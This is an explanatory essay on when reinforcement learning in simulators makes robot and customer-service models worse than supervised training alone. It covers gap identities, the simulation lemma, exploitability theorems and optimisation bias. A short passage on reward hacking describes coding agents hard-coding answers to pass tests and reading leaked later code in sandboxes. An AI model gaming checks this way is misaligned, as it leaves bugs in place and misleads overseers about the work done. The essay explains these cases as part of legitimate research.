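# Why reinforcement learning after supervised training can make a model worse

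## Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Many AI systems are trained in two stages. In supervised training, a model learns to copy recorded examples of good behaviour, such as a person steering a robot arm or a support agent changing a flight booking. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts for itself, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of robots, driving systems, game-playing programs, chat assistants and software agents all use some version of this method. RL usually takes place in a simulator, which here means whatever responds to the model's actions during RL. The simulator can be a physics engine, a learned model of the world, a language model playing a customer, or a sandboxed computer.

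Reinforcement learning in a simulator often makes a model better at its real task, but it can also make the model worse at that task than it was after supervised training alone. The training score doesn't show this decline, because it measures performance in the simulator and keeps rising.

### A drawer and a customer

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to open a drawer. They used two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. People steered the arm through 20 to 50 successful attempts, and software used those recordings to generate 1,000 more in a physics simulator. In the supervised stage, the models learned to reproduce the recorded commands. In the RL stage, they operated a simulated arm and learned from the scores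 their attempts received, while an extra training term kept them close to the real recordings.

The team then tested each model 20 times on a real drawer. OpenVLA never opened it after supervised training but opened it 7 times after RL. The stronger π0.5 improved from 2 successes to 13. The test was small, with 20 attempts and one trained copy of each model, but the gain for π0.5 is too large to be explained by luck in the trials.

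The customer-service version works the same way. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate a public set of example conversations. They then used RL to train it to serve customers played by another language model. The agent could talk, look up records and change them. A program checked the final state of the records and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

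The baseline algorithm, GRPO, trains the model on such rewards by comparing several attempts at the same request. To weight each attempt, it subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 2 attempts out of 8 succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every word and tool call in a successful attempt then becomes more likely, including the useless ones. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

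The agent's success rate, averaged over nine test domains from the τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks, was 22.2% before either stage, 22.7% after supervised training and 34.7% after RL. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an attempt in the original τ-bench succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. A language model plays the customer in these tests too, so the figures are evidence about performance in a simulator, unlike the drawer figures, which are evidence about the real world.

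### The basic vocabulary

In the standard definitions given by *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a state is everything relevant to a decision at a given moment, and a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A trained model is a policy in this sense. In practice, a policy often receives only part of the state.

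| Term | Opening a drawer | Serving a customer |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of arm and drawer; the policy sees a camera image | The customer's wishes, the records, the conversation so far; the policy sees only what the customer writes and the tools return |
| Action | A small movement of the gripper | A message or a tool call |
| Transition | How arm and drawer move in response | How the customer answers and the records change |
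| Reward | High when the drawer opens far enough | 1 if the final records are right, otherwise 0 |

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives at step 20 contributes 0.83 to the return, and the same reward at step 40 contributes 0.68. A policy that opens the drawer sooner therefore gets a higher return.

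Supervised training uses data that someone else produced, while RL mostly uses on-policy data, which the current policy generates by acting. As the policy changes, it gets into different situations, and the simulator has to simulate what happens in situations that nobody recorded.

KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

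Suppose that after RL a policy pulls a handle with probability 0.7 and pushes it with probability 0.3. If the probabilities before RL were 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. If they were 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.082, and swapping the two distributions in the formula changes it to 0.087. Identical distributions give zero. Summing over every possible text is infeasible for a language model, so practitioners estimate the divergence. The usual method, described in Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, is to sample text from the current policy, compute its log-probability under the old and new models, and average the difference.

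J_real is the average return a policy earns in the setting where people will use it, and J_sim is the average return it earns in the simulator. When the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for success, both are success rates. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the performance gap as the absolute difference between the two for a given policy. Keeping the sign is more useful here, so the simulator gap is J_sim minus J_real.

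### Why add RL at all

Mistakes can compound when a model learns by copying demonstrations. A robot that grasps a handle slightly off-centre is in a situation that no demonstration contained, so its next command is more likely to be wrong too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts for itself. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if the errors were independent.

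That is a worst case, and how much it matters depends on the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that with discrete actions, the error grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, and that a different training loss can sometimes remove the dependence on length. The problem is worse for robots, whose actions are usually continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physically stable system.

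RL is one of several ways to address this problem. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the policy act, having the expert label the situations it reaches, and training on those labels too. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, the total error grows roughly in proportion to T. But this method needs an expert available during training, whereas RL needs only a score.

Demonstrations also limit how well a supervised policy can perform, because a perfect copy includes the operator's flaws. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) reports a small example with a drawer-closing robot. The supervised policy had picked up a human habit of rotating the gripper before pushing, and sometimes it barely moved. After RL in simulation, the robot pushed directly. Both versions succeeded in 8 of 10 real-world attempts, so the gain was in efficiency. In *π_RL* (2025), the supervised robot failed its real-world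 task, while the version with RL in simulation succeeded 40% of the time.

RL is hard to do outside simulation. Robots break things, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. RL also needs a lot of experience. Three million steps is a modest amount in simulation, but a real arm would take about 83 hours of uninterrupted motion to complete them at ten commands a second, not counting resets. Conversations with real customers cost money and use up goodwill, and an undertrained agent can do harm in them.

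### Four kinds of simulator

Physics engines compute motion from equations, and Aljalbout and colleagues list what these equations leave out or simplify. Most engines treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid, although real arms bend and real joints have play. Engines approximate contact and friction crudely, which matters a great deal for grasping. Few model the drop in a battery's voltage under load or the wear on parts. Simulated people follow simple scripts.

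World models are neural networks that learn to simulate what follows from an action, often as video. They can capture things that no engineer wrote down, but gaps in their training data limit what they learn. Robot datasets, for example, consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations on actions that should fail, such as releasing an object too early, and found that predictions of success were still widespread. RL would then reward the policy for those actions. The problem is worst in situations unlike the training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) observes that a fixed world model fails most often in states that the policy visits after it has changed.

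In a conversation, the other person acts as the transition function, because their reply determines the state the model faces next. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* and add that language models playing users are far more predictable than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave their information up front and seldom pushed back when the agent made an error, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

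Software sandboxes are copies of digital workplaces, such as a code repository with its tests, a cloned shopping site or an imitation spreadsheet. They can be nearly exact because the originals are software too, and for a self-contained bug fix they often are. But their quality varies a lot. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people across this industry for the research group Epoch AI, quote one lab researcher who complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website". Even a bug-free sandbox tends to lack the context of the real job, such as colleagues who know why the code looks the way it does.

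### What counts as a loss

A loss occurs when RL raises J_sim but leaves the policy with a lower J_real than the supervised policy had. Suppose a supervised policy succeeds 60% of the time in the simulator and 55% in reality, and RL raises the simulator figure to 85%. If the real figure drops to 45%, that is a loss of 10 points. If it rises to 58%, there is no loss, even though the gap between simulator and reality has grown from 5 points to 27. A large gap is therefore a reason to check for a loss, but it doesn't prove that one occurred.

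In one experiment, Suh and colleagues used RL to train an assistant against a language model playing the user, and the assistant's training reward rose. People who compared it with the original assistant preferred it 50.6% of the time, give or take 4.2 points. The RL therefore produced no measurable improvement with real users, but no demonstrable harm either.

Li, Ni and colleagues find in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* that performance typically drops early in RL fine-tuning, when the policy first encounters situations outside its earlier training data, and that further training can reverse the drop. They trained and tested in the same environment, so an imperfect simulator cannot explain these drops. A real-world test early in a run may therefore show a drop that further training would reverse.

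Two other problems can look like a loss but have different remedies. Both are visible in the training curve. When learning is slow, J_sim hardly changes. Shi and colleagues began RL from a policy trained only on real demonstrations, and even after three million steps it could do almost nothing in the simulator because it so rarely earned a reward. When optimisation is unstable, J_sim itself collapses or fluctuates. Lambert reports that in one recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal, instabilities were absent in runs of under 5 turns and increased past 10.

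Reward hacking is harder to distinguish from exploiting an inaccurate simulator, because in both cases the score rises while the work gets worse. In reward hacking, the scoring is faulty but the environment is otherwise accurate. For example, a coding agent might make a failing test pass by hard-coding the answer the test expects. The same edit in the company's real repository would also make the test pass and leave the bug in place, so the sandbox is accurate and the error is in the grading. By contrast, a simulated gripper might lift a cup by a contact that real friction would never hold. Rewarding a lifted cup is correct, but the simulator is inaccurate because a real cup would not rise.

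Some behavior both cheats the grader and exploits an unfaithful environment. Barber and Denain's interviewees, for example, describe models that find a bug's solution by reading later versions of the code left in the sandbox, which a programmer fixing a new bug would not have.

Four causes can produce a loss in the strict sense. The simulator may lack information that the task requires, which limits what RL in that simulator can improve (the simulator bottleneck). RL may favour a policy because the simulator wrongly ranks it above a better one (model exploitation). The policy may learn habits that work in its training environment but fail in others, even if the training environment is accurate (environment overfitting). Training on one kind of input may also change parameters that another skill depended on, so that the policy loses an ability it had before RL (forgetting).

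## When the simulator knows less than the data

Real demonstrations reflect the conditions they were recorded in, including ones nobody wrote down. If some drawers in a kitchen stick, the people steering the robot pull harder on them, and a model trained on the recordings can learn to do the same. A simulator contains only what its builders programmed or, if it is a world model, what it learned from its own training data. If no drawers stick in the simulator, RL there never rewards a policy for handling drawers that do. This limit on what RL can improve is the simulator bottleneck.

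A limit on improvement is not yet a loss. Whether RL makes the policy worse depends on how the simulator gap changes during training.

### Simulated gains and real gains

Write g(π) for the simulator gap of a policy π, so that J_real(π) = J_sim(π) − g(π). This equation holds for the supervised policy π₀ and for the RL policy π₁, and subtracting one from the other gives

J_real(π₁) − J_real(π₀) = [J_sim(π₁) − J_sim(π₀)] − [g(π₁) − g(π₀)]

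The change in the real score equals the change in the simulated score minus the change in the gap, where the gap is the simulated score minus the real score. Suppose the supervised policy scores 40 in the simulator and 70 in reality, and the RL policy scores 90 and 65. The simulated score rises by 50, but the gap rises by 55, from −30 to 25, so the real score falls by 5.

A policy that has learned from real recordings often starts with a negative gap, because simulated images and contacts are unfamiliar to it. In this example, dropping the sign would hide that the policy gets worse at its task, because the absolute gap shrinks from 30 to 25, which looks like progress.

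The identity is just subtraction, so it holds for every simulator and every pair of policies, but it doesn't explain why a gap grows. A large gap does no harm if it stays constant, because the whole simulated gain carries over to reality. Real performance falls exactly when the gap grows by more than the simulated score. RL doesn't inherently prevent this, because it maximises J_sim, which is J_real plus the gap, and a point gained on either raises the training score equally.

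### How large the gap can be

The standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how large the gap can be when a simulator is nearly right at every step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the usual proof and then improves on it.

Suppose the simulator gives the same rewards as reality, all between 0 and 1, and errs only in its transitions. The discounted return then lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. We can measure the transition errors with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let ε be a limit on this distance for a single step from any state. If ε = 0.01, the simulator puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states.

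Let V(s) be the return that a policy can expect from state s in reality, and V̂(s) the return it can expect from s in the simulator. Each equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference, which leaves

V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

Here P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities of each next state s′. The first sum is the cost of a single wrong step. The two distributions disagree about at most ε of the probability, and no state is worth less than 0 or more than 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most ε/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of the same kind of difference one step later. It can't exceed D, the largest difference between V̂ and V in any state. Therefore

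D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD

and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

J_sim and J_real are averages of V̂ and V over the starting states, so they can't differ by more than this limit. The limit has two factors of 1/(1−γ) because every step brings a new chance of error, and each error can affect all later rewards.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the lemma limits the gap to 9.9 on a scale of 100. With ε = 0.01, meaning the simulator is 99% right at each step, the limit rises to 99. No gap can exceed 100 anyway, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about such a simulator over a long task.

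The usual proof is too pessimistic, because it adds a fresh error at every step even after the simulated and real runs have already parted. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−ε)ᵗ, and with equal rewards their limit becomes

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

For the same two error rates this gives 9.0 and 49.7. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr describe a case that reaches this one. In a version of their case with a gripper, the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it holds a cup. The simulated grip never slips, but the real grip slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and the cup is then lost for good. The simulated return is therefore 100, while the real return is about 50.

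The overlap argument also covers the many robot tasks that give a single reward for the final outcome. If only the state after 100 steps counts and ε is 0.001, the simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percentage points. When ε is 0.01, the limit is 63 points.

If such a limit keeps every policy's gap within G in either direction, the gap can change by at most 2G from one policy to another. By the gap identity, any simulated gain above 2G must then include a real gain. In the discounted setting, this guarantee requires a simulated gain of more than 18 points on the 100-point scale at ε = 0.001, and more than 99.5 points at ε = 0.01. Lobel and Parr derive the related result that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2G.

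These guarantees require ε to hold in every state that a policy might reach. Developers usually measure a simulator's error as an average over recorded data, which is weak evidence of its error in states that only the RL policy visits. The average can also be small when the simulator is badly wrong about something rare.

### Can RL in a weak simulator add real skill?

The simulation lemma limits how misleading a simulator can be. A more sweeping argument concludes that a weak simulator can't help at all:

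1. A policy can do well at a real task only to the extent that it has information about that task.
2. The supervised policy got its information from the training data.
3. RL adds only the simulator's responses, and a weak simulator contains no information about the task that the data lacked.
4. Computation alone can't create information about the world.

If all this is right, RL in a weak simulator can't raise real performance above what supervised training on the same data could reach.

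Information theory supports the claim about computation. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let W stand for the facts about the real world, D for the data and π for the final policy. If W affects π only through D, the data-processing inequality states that

I(W; π) ≤ I(W; D)

A world model trained only on D fits this description. It can generate a million attempts at opening a drawer, but any information they contain about real drawers comes from D.

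Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine this argument for language models. They study a procedure in which people compare pairs of answers and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The policy then generates its own answers, the reward model judges them, and the policy trains on the results. The reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, and the policy's new answers contain no new human judgments. A simpler method skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policies if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and policy can express the same set of preferences.

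In practice the longer route did better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares the two routes on models trained to summarise online posts, using GPT-4o to judge their summaries against ones that people had written. A later version of the paper reports that GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summary 26.2% of the time after supervised training and 49.7% after direct training on human comparisons. A second pass over the same comparisons raised this to 52.2%. Replacing that second pass with training on the model's own summaries, ranked by the reward model, raised it to 59.3%. Both routes used the same human comparisons and the same loss function.

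The argument fails because it treats the information in the data as the same thing as the skill that a policy can extract from it. Swamy and colleagues propose that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a network can learn a simple checker from fewer examples than it would need to learn the full behaviour. Training against the checker then limits the search to policies that are best by some simple standard, a much smaller set than all possible policies. In robotics, for instance, a network can learn what an open drawer looks like from a few examples, but it needs many to learn the right motor commands for every handle and starting position.

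If the proposal is right, the advantage should vanish where checking a summary is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, the longer route scored 23.2% against 21.9% for direct training. In the second test, summaries were scored by their word overlap with a hidden reference text, so an exact checker would have to contain the reference. The longer route gained nothing (0.352 against 0.354). The team also nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the model generated its own summaries. This barely helped, so the number of samples doesn't explain the advantage.

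These experiments provide no direct evidence about physics engines. When a language model writes a summary, each transition adds a word to the text, which the computer does exactly, so the reward model is the only imperfect part. The results show that RL can draw more skill out of information that is already present, but they don't show what happens when a fact is missing.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to using classical information theory, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The game-playing program AlphaZero started from only the rules of chess, with no human games, and reached superhuman strength. But an observer with unlimited computing power could work out perfect chess from the rules, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity, a measure of the structure that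 an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They show that computation can increase epiplexity, but warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

AlphaZero's simulator was complete because the rules of chess fully define the game. AlphaZero's success shows how much a model can learn from a correct simulator. If the simulator had left out a rule, AlphaZero could not have learned that rule through any amount of play.

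For most robots, even a weak simulator probably provides some information that the data lacks. Twenty demonstrations of a drawer opening may never show what happens when the gripper misses the handle, but even a crude physics engine can simulate thousands of misses. The simulator may provide less information than the data about friction but much more about geometry.

Suppose a simulator leaves out a factor, such as sticking drawers, and two policies differ only in how they handle it. Both earn the same simulated return, so the return does not favor the one that handles it better. RL can still improve everything else the policy does. It may even help with the missing factor by luck, for example if training with varied friction makes the robot's grip more robust.

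### A crude simulator and an accurate one

A block-pushing simulator with far too much friction might make every policy succeed half as often as in reality, because the blocks don't travel far enough. A policy with a real success rate of 60% scores 30% in the simulator, and a better one with 80% scores 40%. If RL moves from the first to the second, the simulated gain is 10 points, the real gain is 20, and the gap between simulated and real success goes from −30 to −40 points. The simulator is wrong about every policy, and the simulation lemma would give a useless bound, but RL still finds the right policy because the simulator ranks the policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the same distinction between the size of a simulator's errors and their effect on the ranking.

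Suppose 30% of real drawers stick, but the simulator contains only smooth ones, which it reproduces perfectly. The supervised policy has learned from people to pull slowly at first, then harder if nothing moves. This sometimes takes too long, so the policy opens 80% of smooth drawers and 60% of sticking ones. RL replaces this habit with one quick pull, which opens 95% of smooth drawers and 10% of sticking ones.

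| | Smooth drawers (the simulator) | Sticking drawers | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| RL policy | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |

The simulated score rises by 15 points and the real score falls by 4.5. RL removed the careful pull because it took time in the simulator and had no benefit there. A bottleneck turns into a loss when the supervised policy has learned something useful that the simulator does not reward.

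The loss depends on how common the missing factor is. If fewer than about 23% of real drawers stuck, the gain on smooth drawers would outweigh the loss on sticking ones, and the same RL run would improve the robot. The simulator's overall accuracy matters less than whether it leaves out something that would change which policy is best.

### Tests on real robots

Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *WCM*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 real demonstrations of a robot arm putting a carrot on a plate, then trained it with RL for 1,000 steps in ManiSkill, a physics simulator, with 64 attempts per step. For comparison, they ran RL on a second copy of π0.5 that had learned from 16,800 simulated demonstrations generated by a rule-based program. They tested each policy on the real arm 25 times per object.

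| Supervised data | Stage | Simulated success | Carrot | Banana | Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | Supervised | 6.9% | 13/25 | 2/25 | 4/25 |
| 50 real demonstrations | After RL | 73.5% | 11/25 | 8/25 | 9/25 |
| 16,800 simulated demonstrations | Supervised | 47.0% | 0/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| 16,800 simulated demonstrations | After RL | 91.9% | 7/25 | 7/25 | 6/25 |

The policy trained on real data improved more than tenfold in the simulator, a gain of 67 points, but did slightly worse on the real carrot, the object in its human demonstrations. The gap identity doesn't apply exactly because the simulated figure is an average over many objects, but the simulated gain clearly didn't carry over to the real carrot task.

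The drop from 13 to 11 could easily be due to chance. With 25 attempts per policy, the true change could be anything from a loss of about 36 percentage points to a gain of about 20. The evidence for improvement on the other two objects is stronger. Banana and pepper together went from 6 successes in 50 attempts to 17, which chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain. Whether RL made this robot better or worse therefore depends on its job, because J_real is an average over the robot's actual work. J_real may have fallen for a robot that handles only carrots, but it rose for one that handles all three objects equally often.

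Fei and colleagues suggest that the policy adapted its visual features to the simulator in a way that suited grasping in general, and partly forgot the carrot. They also call the simulator "completely idealized" and say it lacks disturbances such as variations in motor temperature. Their test can't separate these explanations, because forgetting and missing information would both lower the carrot score.

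The comparison with simulated demonstrations is clearer. Fifty real demonstrations led to 13 successes with the carrot, while 16,800 simulated ones led to none. The real recordings evidently contained something the simulator lacked, perhaps only the look of real camera images. RL in the same simulator then raised the policy trained on simulated demonstrations from 0 successes in 75 attempts to 20, so the policy could still learn from simulated experience after imitating it.

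The second policy had also learned everything it knew about the task from the simulator, so RL could not train away any real-world knowledge of it. Other large gains also started from weak policies. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 5.6% of real attempts, averaged over five tasks, and in 33.4% after RL in a simulator with no randomised variation. In *π_RL*, the 20 demonstrations came from a motion-planning program, and real success rose from zero to 40%. That team had also made its simulator more realistic by rendering photorealistic scenes and matching the simulated camera to the real one.

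A supervised policy trained on real data has more to lose from RL in a simulator, but the results for such policies are often good too. In the drawer-closing test of *RLinf-VLA*, the supervised policy and the RL policy each succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The supervised data combined 20 real demonstrations with 1,000 simulated ones, and the team adjusted the real camera and arm to match the simulator. A score of 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the test could easily have missed a gain or loss of 20 points. The robot learned a more direct push through RL, but this is a real gain only if J_real rewards speed, as a discounted return does. Shi and colleagues kept real demonstrations in the training throughout, and their robots opened more drawers after RL.

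Learned simulators can also help. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), RL with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, starting from a policy trained on 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out this gain. RL may have made better use of what the demonstrations already contained, and a world model that has also learned from other video adds information from that video.

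*VLaRL* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of gains. They fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, Flower and GR00T N1.7, on 32 real demonstrations for each of four tasks and then froze them. RL in simulation trained only a small added network, which corrected the frozen model's movements. Real-world success rates rose in all eight combinations of model and task, with 40 attempts for each condition. Flower went from 67.5% to 100% at pressing buttons and from 22.5% to 50% at pushing blocks, and GR00T went from 17.5% to 45% at stacking cups.

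The block-pushing figures are an example of successful transfer. In the simulator, RL raised success from 42.5% to 67.5%. The gap between simulated and real success was 20 points before RL and 17.5 points after it, so the real gain was slightly larger than the simulated one. The simulator was much too easy, but by about the same amount for both policies.

Saito and colleagues addressed the bottleneck in two ways. They trained another network on matching real and simulated recordings to make the simulated image features resemble real ones, which brought some of the missing information into the simulation. Without this network, real-world performance dropped substantially. They also scaled each correction down to a tenth of its original size. RL left the supervised model unchanged, so it could not erase what the model had learned from the demonstrations, but a bad correction could still have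 spoiled a good grasp.

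## How RL exploits a simulator's errors

If every drawer in a simulator slides smoothly, a robot can lose its careful pull during RL because pulling carefully earns no extra reward. Other errors do more damage because they reward behaviour that fails in reality. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports such an error in a world model of a robot arm that picks up a cube. When the gripper missed the cube, the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Sommer and Schilling had trained a network to plan the arm's movements inside this world model, where a missed grasp could look as good as a proper one.

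Taking advantage of a simulator's errors in this way is called model exploitation. Almost every imperfect simulator contains errors that make it possible, but a given training run may not find them.

### Why some pair of policies is almost always in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact definition. A transition model is a rule for what follows from each action, and here one transition model is the simulator and the other is reality. They are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

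J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

The definition is ordinal, meaning it depends only on which policy ranks higher, not on the size of the gap. By this definition, the crude block-pushing simulator was not exploitable, but the more accurate smooth-drawer simulator was.

The main theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and all the policies within some small distance of it, including those made by changing its action probabilities slightly in each state separately. For such a set, either the simulator and reality rank all the policies identically, or the pair is exploitable. The only exceptions are cases where every policy earns the same return in the simulator or in reality.

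Two rankings can differ without reversing any pair. For example, a simulator's ranking could differ from the real one only by giving equal scores to two policies that handle sticking drawers differently. The theorem shows that on a large set of policies, such ties can't be the only difference, and some other pair must be in reverse order.

A small example shows why. A robot's success depends on how fast it moves and how hard it grips, and more of either helps both in the simulator and in reality:

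| Change | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of speed | +2 | +1 |
| One more unit of grip | +1 | +2 |
| One more unit of speed, one less of grip | +1 | −1 |

Speed and grip both help in the simulator, as they do in reality. The simulator's only error is in how much each one helps, and that is enough to reverse the ranking of two policies.

The general proof works the same way. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it has a gradient, the direction of change that raises it fastest. If the simulated and real gradients point in different directions at even one policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction throughout a small region, they must do so everywhere because the returns are ratios of polynomials, and the two returns then rank all policies identically.

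The theorem still holds if we restrict the search to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a policy that observes the full state. Robots have continuous positions and see only camera images, and the paper leaves both extensions to future work. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many states, so it usually can't change its behaviour in just one state, and the policies it can represent may not form a large enough set for the theorem to apply. The speed-and-grip argument still applies to such a network if two of its parameters trade off differently in the simulator and in reality. For a short list of policies, such as ten saved checkpoints, the simulator's ranking may be entirely correct, but nobody has found a simple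 general condition that guarantees it.

The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show that a given training run will move from the better policy to the worse one. In the speed-and-grip example, RL would at first improve both scores. Following the simulator's gradient adds two units of speed for every unit of grip, which raises the simulated score by 5 and the real score by 4. Once the motors reach a limit and more speed means less grip, RL can raise the simulated score only by trading grip for speed, which lowers the real score. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the reversal, which could be a hundredth of a point.

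Reward hacking has the same mathematical form, but with two reward functions instead of two transition models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any pair of policies whose ranking a faulty simulator reverses, some faulty reward function would reverse the same ranking in an accurate simulator. The converse is false. If a task gives a reward of 1 for every press of a green button, whatever else happens, a faulty reward function could reward the red button instead. With the correct reward function, no error in the simulated physics could make a policy that always presses red look better than one that always presses green.

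### A tolerance for small reversals

Since developers can tolerate tiny reversals, the paper also defines a form of exploitation that ignores them. For a tolerance c, two transition models are c-exploitable if one policy scores more than c points higher than another in the simulator but more than c points lower in reality.

Unlike the strict version, this one can be ruled out. Let ε again be the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities at a single step, with rewards between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ sets an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. From Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, the paper derives a safe horizon:

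H = ½ [ 1 + c + √( (1−c)² + 4c/ε ) ]

If the effective horizon is at most H, no pair of policies can be c-exploitable. For a tolerance of one point, H is 1 + 1/√ε. This gives a safe horizon of 11 steps when ε = 0.01 and about 33 when ε = 0.001. For a safe horizon of 100 steps, the simulator can assign at most about 0.0001 of the probability to wrong outcomes.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest reversal possible with a simulator. This equals Lobel and Parr's limit on the simulator gap, which is 9.0 points at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. A simple example reaches that limit. Suppose a robot can hold a cup with either of two grips. In reality, the first never slips and the second slips with probability 0.001 at each step, but the simulator swaps these probabilities. Switching from the first grip to the second raises the simulated return from 91 to 100 and lowers the real return from 100 to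 91.

For most simulators, the largest reversal is smaller than the formula allows. In the paper's two worked examples of exploitable pairs, both with γ = 0.9 and a maximum return of 10, the largest reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allows 8.79 and 8.52.

The guarantee is also limited because it excludes only cases where the simulated gain and the real loss are both large. A small simulated gain can still come with a large real loss. Suppose the second grip holds the cup at a slightly worse angle and earns 0.911 per step instead of 1. Switching to it now raises the simulated return by only 0.1, from 91.0 to 91.1, but lowers the real return by about 17, from 100 to 83.

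### Why training selects overrated policies

Even when a simulator's errors are random and favour no policy in advance, choosing the policy with the highest score tends to select one whose score the errors happened to raise.

Suppose 100 candidate policies are equally good in reality, but the simulator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the winner's score is about 12.5 points too high on average.

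If all 100 candidates are really 5 points worse than the supervised policy, and the simulator scores the supervised policy correctly, training will appear to improve the score by 7.5 points when it has actually lowered it by 5. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, from 7.7 points for the best of 10 to 16.2 points for the best of 1,000.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can still improve the robot if the candidates differ enough in true quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, around the same average of 5 below the supervised policy, the winner of 100 scores 12.7 points above the supervised policy in the simulator and is 3.9 points better in reality. The simulator still overstates the gain by 8.8 points. With the other numbers unchanged, choosing the winner does harm only if the standard deviation of true quality is below about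 3.5 points.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They study robots that train in several simulators at once, each with randomly drawn masses, friction and delays. A drawer example shows the effect. Half of all drawers are stiff and half are loose, and the robot can learn one of three pulls:

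| Policy | Stiff drawers | Loose drawers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pull | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Gentle pull | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Medium pull | 85% | 85% | 85% |

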